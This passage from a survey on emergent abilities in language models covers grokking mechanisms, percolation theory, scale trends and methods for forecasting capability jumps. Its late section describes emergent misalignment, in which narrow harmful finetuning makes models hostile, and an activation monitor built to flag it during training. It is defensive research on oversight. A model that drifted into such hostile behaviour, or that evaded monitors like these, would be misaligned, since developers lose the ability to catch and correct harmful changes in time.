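Some evidence supports the assumption that abilities follow the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same corpus have similar capabilities at the same loss, even if their architectures differ. However, the relation is not always predictable, and performance doesn't always improve as the loss falls. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) counted the facts that models had lastingly learned by each checkpoint. A simple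 predictor of these counts, based on word sequences in the data, matched about three times better between models with 70 and 160 million parameters when the clock was held-out loss instead of training steps. This is the absolute loss, since normalising it would discard the information that makes it a useful clock.

Dividing a run's loss by its own final value removes any difference that stays proportional throughout training. If a model's reducible loss is 20% too high throughout its run, its normalised curve doesn't change, but by the formula the model may never reach c. Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity models with their own earlier ones, which had a different vocabulary, context length and mixture of training text. At 20 tokens per parameter and with similar timescales, the normalised curves still loosely coincided. Yet the choice of training text can greatly affect a model's abilities.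 The 900-million-parameter Celerity model scored 64.5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while a model with the same design trained on a more general corpus scored 54.7%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model trained on the general corpus scored higher, with 55.5% against Celerity's 47.9%.

A sudden change in one ability may also be too small to show up in the loss curve. Suppose a task accounts for one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0 within a few steps. The average loss falls by 0.0005, which is 0.1% of a reducible loss of 0.5. With a noise floor of 1%, the drop would be invisible, and the curves of two models would coincide even if it happened 3% of the way through one run and 80% of the way through the other. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that Pythia runs of the same size acquire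 some abilities at very different times.

The best run length may also depend on how quality is measured. Chickering and colleagues found that the loss of their image generators was best at about 200 image tokens per parameter, whatever the compute budget. But FID and KID, two common measures of how closely generated images resemble real ones, were best when training data grew much faster than model size. The opposite was true for CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its description. If these measures follow a formula like the one for the loss, their curves can't all coincide in the same set of runs, because run length would have to grow with model size at a different rate for each.

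Nobody has yet shown a comparable collapse for abilities in language models. Bergsma and colleagues list it as future work, and warn that changing the training data late in a run can break the link between the loss and performance on tests.

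## Sharp changes that remain after correction

A better metric can't remove every sudden gain, because sometimes the loss drops suddenly as well. Grokking is the best-studied case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Each epoch used the same 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The network soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other questions stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. The loss on those other questions also dropped suddenly.

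### A gradual mechanism behind a sudden gain

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes turning by one angle and then by the other. For inputs a and b, the score it gives each possible answer c is roughly

score of c = sum over k of αₖ × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the αₖ are constants and k takes only five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the paper calls key frequencies. For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998, but with k = 35 it gets −0.990.

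This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores. To check that the network relies on the mechanism, the researchers kept only the key frequencies in the output, which lowered the test loss by 70%. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the network's internal activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

They then looked for the same mechanism earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are removed.

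| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves are flat, but the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly uses the general solution even for questions it has already memorised. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), this doesn't help on new questions at first because noise from the memorised solution swamps the general one. Weight decay favours the general solution, which needs smaller weights, and the test loss falls as the memorised solution disappears.

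The mechanism behind a sharp change in behaviour can therefore have been growing for thousands of epochs. Some internal changes were abrupt too. During cleanup, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, and the network quickly concentrated on a few frequencies.

The three phases appeared in all five seeds. Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in every run, but the later phases came at different times. Stretching one run's timeline so that its grokking lined up with another's would therefore misalign their memorisation. Tiny changes to the starting weights can cause such differences. Havlík cites a finding that changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter a run as much as replacing them all.

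The delay also depends on the amount of data. When the training set contained 60% or more of the questions, the network generalised without delay. With 10 or 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Modulo 401, it generalised immediately at every weight decay tested, which fits Song and Ye's prediction that grokking disappears for large primes.

But a jump can occur without a delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, but in sudden drops as the model learned individual digits. One digit's drop, at about step 270, was visible when the loss was measured separately for each token, but not in the average loss, because it overlapped with another digit's drop.

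These measures require a lot of hindsight. The key frequencies come from the finished network and differ between seeds, though a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies gives similar curves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of the key frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some parts of a network a head start. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) needed different measures for modular addition and multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce different circuits even for addition alone. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a run would grok.

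### A transition that moves when the data change

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, require more than a steep curve to call an ability emergent. Performance on a task that needs the ability must improve discontinuously, several tasks must improve at the same time, and the improvement must coincide with the model learning some regularity in the data.

They tested this on an artificial language with two kinds of regularity. A grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints fix which words belong together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones, and build sentences from given words. Every training step used new sentences, so the amount of data grew with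 training time.

Averaged over three seeds, the results showed three phases of learning. The model mastered the grammar within about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects go together rose from almost zero to perfect, and the loss dropped. Unscrambling and sentence building improved shortly afterwards. Much later, the model began to learn which descriptions fit which entities, and its accuracy on these rose from a plateau of 10 to 15% to between 30 and 35%. Memorising the pairs it had seen could have given at most 20%, so it must have been inferring unseen pairs.

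Lubana and colleagues explain the third phase with percolation, the theory of how separate clusters in a network join up. Their network links an entity to a property whenever the two appear together in the training data. If "man" and "lawyer" share several properties, the model can infer that other properties of one also suit the other, but only within a connected cluster.

Let E be the number of entities in a class, K the number of properties, and p the share of possible pairs that the model has seen. An entity is then linked to about pK properties, and each of those to about pE entities, so two steps through the network lead to p²EK entities. If this number is below 1, chains of links die out and the clusters stay small. If it is above 1, the chains keep growing and one cluster takes in much of the class. The threshold is

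p = 1/√(EK)

which corresponds to √(EK) pairs. With 90 entities and 1,800 properties per class, that is about 400 of 162,000 pairs, or 0.25%.

If the model collects pairs at a steady rate, the time of the transition should grow as √K when only the number of properties, K, changes. Other explanations would imply different shifts.

| What sets the time of the transition | Time grows as | Delay with four times as many properties |
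|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to the number of properties | K⁰ | None |
| Percolation | K^0.5 | 2 times as late |
| Seeing every pair, or a fixed share of them | K¹ | 4 times as late |

The researchers varied the number of descriptive properties. When they divided the training time by √K, the transition points lined up, both in the share of valid descriptions and in the average probability that the model gave to a valid one. The second measure is continuous, so a threshold in the scoring can't be responsible for the transition. The points at which the model learned the grammar and the subject–verb–object constraints did not move, as expected, since those parts of the language had not changed.

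### Why the shift matters more than the steepness

A steep curve is weak evidence because many things can produce one, including an all-or-nothing score, a logarithmic axis and widely spaced checkpoints. None of these explains why the transition comes twice as late when the language has four times as many properties, while the timing of other transitions in the same run doesn't change. The percolation account does explain this, and a different shift would have been evidence against it.

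The third transition is a fairly gentle bend, after which accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of training time. Percolation predicts a bend because the largest cluster grows continuously from the threshold instead of appearing at full size.

The test is limited because Lubana and colleagues had already seen that more properties delay the transition when they introduced the theory, and they checked the exponent on the same runs, although they derived its value of 0.5 instead of fitting it. They describe the match as qualitative. With a fourfold increase in properties, exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 would delay the transition by factors of 1.7 and 2.3, so distinguishing them from 0.5 requires measuring the timing of the transitions precisely. The theory also does not predict the training step at which the transition occurs, since that depends on how often the model must see a pair before learning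 it.

Unscrambling descriptive sentences didn't follow the prediction. Its transition points lined up only when the researchers divided time by K^1.5, which means that having four times as many properties delays the transition eightfold. They found that exponent by looking at the curves, so it describes the data but doesn't support the theory. They leave the discrepancy for future work.

### Jumps in the loss across model sizes

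The changes in these experiments appear as training continues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) that also found a jump across model sizes. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. The amount a model learned from the biographies changed sharply with the model's size and with the biographies' share of the mixture, and the jump remained when the researchers measured learning by the loss on held-out text. Below a critical share, the models memorised almost nothing, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The explanation is that a model has limited capacity and has to divide it between the two sources.

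Run length still matters. The training needed grows exponentially as the share r of biographies shrinks. If it were exactly exp(c/r) tokens, with c a constant, each run length would have its own threshold in r, but extending the run from 10 to 100 billion tokens would lower that threshold by only about 9%. Longer training moves such a threshold far less than it moves the threshold for a change that always comes after 5 billion tokens.

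But the same survey also describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. The study analysed 1,186 publicly ranked models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on the other six. The curves were continuous, and some fell again among the largest models. This is good evidence against a universal size at which these abilities appear, but it doesn't rule out jumps in individual model families, because an average over models with thresholds at different sizes rises gradually, just as an average over seeds does.

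### A test on six sizes

None of this shows whether changes generally come earlier or later in larger models. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on Pythia with pre-registered measures, thresholds and decision rules, so that no one could adjust a threshold after seeing the data until a trend appeared. The study covers six model sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four types of task.

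Xun fitted a line relating the onset of the change to the base-10 logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87, which is indeterminate under the protocol's rule.

The interval includes zero, but it also includes large effects in both directions, so it doesn't show that size makes no difference. If the slope refers to the base-10 logarithm of the onset step, a model ten times larger could change at a quarter of the step or at seven times the step. Even if the slope is measured in checkpoints, most of which are a factor of two apart, the range runs from about a third earlier to 80% later. We could rule out an important trend only if every effect in the interval were too small to matter. The estimate for induction heads comes closer to this, because its interval is much narrower.

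Six models are enough to detect only a very strong trend. On the first reading, the onset would have to shift by a factor of roughly five for each tenfold increase in size before an interval this wide excluded zero. Across the sizes tested, that would be a shift by a factor of more than 20, while the whole measurement window spans a factor of 143.

The measurement window causes a separate problem for one of Xun's measures, how well a simple decoder can read the relevant information from the model's activations. This measure was already near its maximum at step 1,000 at every model size, so its onset came before the first checkpoint and any trend in it can't be seen. Without a checkpoint of the untrained network, we also can't tell whether the models had learned this information or were merely passing on something in the prompt.

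Xun acknowledges that the negative result may come from testing too few model sizes, but elsewhere calls the lag between internal information and its effect on behaviour "scale-invariant within our range". The evidence for this is another interval that includes zero, from −0.72 to 0.44, so this too is unproven. Xun also reports that answers began to reflect the information later in larger models, which suggests at least one lag grows with size.

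Information that a decoder can read from a model's activations need not influence the model's answer. Xun pushed the activations along the decoder's direction and found no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. For the two largest models, however, the noise in this measurement was about twice the largest effect seen anywhere, so a small influence could have gone unnoticed. The evidence linking mechanism to behaviour is much stronger for Nanda and colleagues' network, where removing the key frequencies destroyed the ability.

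Xun also found that mislabelled checkpoints can produce a false jump. A widely copied set of checkpoints for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model contained identical weights under different step numbers. Scores from these files would stay flat and then jump at the first genuine later checkpoint.

### Abilities that depend on worked examples

Even a real jump in scores may come from an ability other than the one the test is meant to measure. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that many emergent abilities come from in-context learning, the use of examples given in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge,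 which requires remembered facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of language more than reasoning.

This could reduce many separate jumps to one. GPT-3's addition test also relied on worked examples, so the steep rise in scores may partly reflect how well the larger models used the examples.

The survey argues that the finding may be out of date because newer models have advanced so much, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. But a high score doesn't show how a model solves the problems, so it is a reason to repeat the experiment but doesn't refute the finding.

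A more serious objection is that in-context learning also improves with scale, so the account replaces many jumps with one that still needs explaining. Lubana and colleagues themselves count in-context learning as emergent, because it improves several tasks at once. Induction heads don't explain the improvement with scale, since they form at about the same time in training in models of different sizes. Examples in the prompt can also help by showing the model which task to perform and in what format to answer, so a model that fails without them may still have the skill.

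### Emergence without a jump

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell reject the dispute's premise that emergence requires a jump. They argue that a system shows emergence when a new, simpler description becomes enough to predict its behaviour, without reference to the details underneath. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and mass without tracking each molecule. Such a description can become available gradually.

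A jump isn't sufficient for emergence either. A computer program may fail until someone adds its last missing part and then work perfectly, without becoming any simpler to describe. The paper lists five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present: a new organisation that arises with scale, a rapid change of phase, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task on another.

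They are especially cautious about language models because training adjusts every parameter to fit highly complex data. They call this "knowledge-in" emergence and contrast it with "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex patterns. A trained model might match the structure of its data piece by piece without forming a simpler internal model, so test scores can't establish emergence.

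Their standard is hard to meet, as their own candidates show. A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. But later work described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence weak that the network uses it to choose moves. The modular addition network fits their standard better. Five frequencies predict most of its output, and interventions confirm that the network depends on them. By their standard, the network would count as emergent even if its test accuracy had risen gradually.

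However, hardly anyone can apply this standard to large models. The paper that proposes it gives no measure of how much simpler the new description has to be, and acknowledges that it has no theory of which tasks require an internal reorganisation. The survey, which adopts the same criterion, notes that most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei and colleagues remain untested against it. For now, when an ability is described as "not shown to be emergent", the only reason is often that nobody has found its mechanism.

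The definition also does not address whether small models give any warning of what larger ones will do. Suppose a model acquires a harmful ability through a vast collection of special cases, with no simpler description of how it works. Krakauer and colleagues would not call this emergence, but a developer who had tested only smaller models could still be caught unprepared.

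## Forecasting a change before it happens

Under the original definition, an emergent ability also cannot be predicted from smaller models. Researchers have challenged this claim with two kinds of forecast. One uses weak models to predict how far training must progress, or how large a model must be, before an ability appears, which would help a developer plan a model. The other predicts when an ability will appear in a run already under way.

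### Finetuning weak models to forecast stronger ones

If every available model scores at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) created one by finetuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Finetuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, so the ability shows up in weaker models. Finetuning on more examples moves this threshold to a still higher loss.

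Snell and colleagues treat performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a point of emergence E, after which it rises in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance and A is the slope. The point of emergence depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fit all the constants together, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, the formula puts the point of emergence at a loss of 2.16 for finetuning on 10,000 examples, 2.01 for finetuning on 500, and 1.78 for a prompt with five examples. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.9 could observe the first two points and forecast the third.

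The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored at or near chance on four benchmarks, and used the other two models to find the loss at which the ability appeared on each benchmark. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of that loss (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked.

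| Benchmark | Content | Compute at emergence, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is generous because it is based on the earliest successful forecast, even though a later one that used more checkpoints failed. Snell and colleagues attribute that failure to noise. They also compared several versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks, so the results aren't a blind test.

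For a harder case, they used APPS, a set of programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always fail. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The fitted law puts the point of emergence 0.15 nats below that model's loss. They convert this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check the forecast. The conversion also shows how loose a tolerance of 0.1 nats can be. If 0.15 nats separates 70 from 325 billion parameters, then 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of between two and three in model size on that part of the curve.

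A fourfold range is also small compared with the gaps between published models. GPT-3's addition scores jumped between two models whose training compute differed by a factor of almost 14. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has forecast performance for models with a thousand times more compute, but only on tasks where the smaller models had already begun to improve.

### Other forecasts from weaker models

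*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) extracts a few common factors from many public models' benchmark scores and uses them to predict other abilities, including some described as emergent. The researchers registered their predictions in May 2024, and these held for models released later, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. However, the method forecasts an ability from a model's performance on other tests, not directly from a training plan.

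Weak models can be useful for forecasting even without finetuning. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that on HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of everyday reasoning, small models that did no better than guessing still made predictions that correlated strongly with those of large models. But the correlation alone isn't enough to predict the model size at which accuracy will rise.

A forecasting method that works on a few chosen benchmarks may not work on others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On the rest, performance jumped, fell, changed direction, varied too much or showed no trend. A method like Snell and colleagues' might help with the jumps, but it assumes that performance stays flat and then improves.

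It also relies on pretraining loss as the measure of progress, which works best within one model family. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their accuracy. Combining measures of how well each model predicted the tokens of worked solutions gave a correlation of 0.81. Within a single training run, similar measures forecast accuracy from early checkpoints over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

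### What counts as an event

Aoyama and colleagues derived a formula that can be used before training starts to predict when induction heads will form. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986 on the runs used to fit the formula. But it uses only batch size and context size, so it predicts the same time for runs that differ only in their random seed. This is a problem for abilities whose timing depends on the seed, like those in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*.

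Howe tried to forecast each run separately, using the formation of a previous-token head as the alarm for the later ability to use repeated text. Each forecast could use only the measurements so far and raise at most one alarm. Lead time was measured from the alarm to the appearance of the ability, and an alarm raised after that received no credit.

The event needs a definition that doesn't depend on the rest of the run. Howe measures how much better a model predicts repeated text, and dates the ability to the point where this advantage reaches 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. An earlier rule used 50% of each run's maximum. It failed twice, including in one Pythia run where a single outlier late in training distorted the date.

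Suppose the advantage climbs to 8 nats early in a run and stays there, so the halfway criterion is 4. One stray reading of 20 raises the criterion to 10, and the ability now seems to arrive at the time of that reading. The rule also can't define an event in a live forecast, because nobody knows a run's maximum until the run is over. And a run that never learns the task can still meet the criterion by crossing half of its own tiny maximum.

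### Runs in which the event never comes

A monitor that sounds an alarm in every run will never miss an event, so Howe also scores monitors on runs without an event. Some of these runs are censored, meaning they might have changed with more training, so an alarm in them may be correct. Others have learned a structure that blocks the ability. In a third group, the researcher has deliberately made the ability impossible to learn. Under the rules, a monitor may raise false alarms in at most 5% of the runs without an event, and the tuning and test data must each include at least five such runs.

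For the main experiment, Howe trained ten models on a language without repetition and five models with only one layer, too few for induction. The alarm didn't sound in any of them. In the 30 normal runs, a threshold on the training loss ranked the runs by when the change happened as well as the alarm did, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, compared with 975 for the alarm, because the threshold detected the change while it was already happening. A high correlation between alarm and event therefore isn't enough to show that a forecast is useful.

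Howe then fixed the rule, predicting that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs with different settings.

| Test | Events inside the predicted interval | Median lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

The interval is 300 steps wide, while the events in the original 30 runs were spread over 1,750 steps. The alarm therefore gives a range about one-sixth as wide as the settings alone do.

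### Where the forecasts failed

The rule failed in a language designed to defeat it. In that language, attending to the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, so the head forms even in models that can't acquire the later ability. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability was blocked. Howe had also planned a stricter alarm, which requires both the head and an early improvement in behaviour at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and a median lead of 1,900 steps in the ten normal ones.

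Across all the experiments, the appropriate alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. By the same rule of three that applies to test questions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, so 33 runs are too few to show that it is within the 5% limit.

The fixed interval also failed when Howe changed the training speed, so the later version multiplies the alarm step by 1.19 instead of adding 975.

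Howe's 466 grokking runs show that a monitor can easily fail when training changes. In networks that classify handwritten digits, a forecaster combining several signals warned of grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead. Most of that lead disappeared when Howe intervened on the size of the weights, because the forecaster relied on weight size to avoid false alarms. Another signal had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation but failed on fresh runs, because it had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than the approach of grokking.

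The successful forecasts concern one ability in small models, and Howe knew in advance which internal change to watch. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows of such a precursor. A developer with a single large run also has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms, though Howe suggests that some could be created by removing the relevant training data.

### Earlier alarms and more false ones

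A monitor with a lower threshold can usually give earlier warning, but it will also raise false alarms in more runs. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured this trade-off on transformers learning modular addition. They tracked the probabilities each transformer gave to the correct answers on 100 training questions, and fitted a simple linear model to how these changed over short stretches of training. A poor fit suggests that the transformer is entering a transition.

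They tested three alarm rules on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in advance | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error above 10 times its baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error above 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

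All three rules produced more false alarms than correct alarms. The lead of 1,068 steps is also uncertain (95% interval 142 to 2,426), and the same rule detected none of the grokking runs in another set of seeds.

Whether six false alarms are acceptable for four correct ones depends on the response. An extra evaluation may take little compute, but halting a large run is disruptive. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) stress the same issue for tipping points in general in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, and add that a forecast needs a finite time horizon so that people can check it. A forecast that a run will grok can't be proved wrong unless it sets a limit, such as 2,000 steps, because the run could always grok later.

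### Detecting misalignment as it appears

In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. "Emergent" here refers to a change in behaviour during finetuning, not to model size. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues built a monitor for this change in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026).

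The researchers first found seven directions in each model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model trained on earlier runs converted the seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if this estimate exceeded 6%.

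On finetuning datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. But it gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the measured rate crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint and four later. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints about ten steps apart.

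This result is unsurprising because Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. A perfect version would cross 6% exactly when behaviour did. To give warning, a monitor would have to estimate the rate at a later checkpoint. The data also can't rule out a short lead. If a run becomes dangerous at step 60, a lead proportionally as long as Howe's would last about nine steps and could fall between two checkpoints.

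The monitor is still useful for deciding which checkpoints to examine more closely. It needs no written answers and no second model to grade them, and all five false positives came from runs that became dangerous later. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it for screening rather than as a consistent early warning.

### Relative time and time to act

We need relative time to find out whether two runs follow the same course at different speeds, but absolute time determines whether anyone can respond to an alarm. In the next example, both runs have the same relative lead, each step takes two seconds, and the developer needs an hour to investigate an alarm and decide what to do.

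| | Slow run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| Internal change | Step 42,000 | Step 4,200 |
| Change in behaviour | Step 50,000 | Step 5,000 |
| Relative lead | 16% | 16% |
| Lead in steps | 8,000 | 800 |
| Lead in time | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Least warning with a check every 500 steps | 4.2 hours | 10 minutes |

The precursor is equally reliable in both runs, but in the fast one the behaviour changes before the developer has finished investigating. More frequent checks would recover at most 17 minutes. To act in time, the developer would have to pause the run automatically when the alarm sounds, or find an earlier precursor.

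The relative lead depends on the date of the event, so nobody can calculate it beforehand. Howe instead predicts the event by multiplying the alarm step. In Howe's last blind test, the interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, which is steps 4,660 to 5,710 in the fast run and 46,600 to 57,100 in the slow run. The slow run gives more warning, but its interval is also ten times as wide in steps. A cautious developer would plan for the early end of the interval, which leaves 15 minutes after the alarm in the fast run and 2.6 hours in the slow one.

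A signal that comes very early relative to a change can still be a poor guide to when the change will happen. In Xu's slowest runs on nested brackets, the signal came after about 4% of the training time, which leaves plenty of time to act. But at another learning rate, it began at step 1,000 with one seed and step 13,500 with another.

The time a developer has to act also depends on how long each step takes. If the fast run belongs to a larger model whose steps take 20 seconds each, its 800 steps also last 4.4 hours, and the developer has as much time as in the slow run. If the speed-up comes from a change in the training method, the steps may not be any slower. Nghiem and colleagues mostly used a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and the models' activations drifted over roughly 60 steps. When they finetuned all the parameters, the drift had levelled off by step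 10, their first checkpoint after the start. A warning that took up 16% of those ten steps would last less than two steps.
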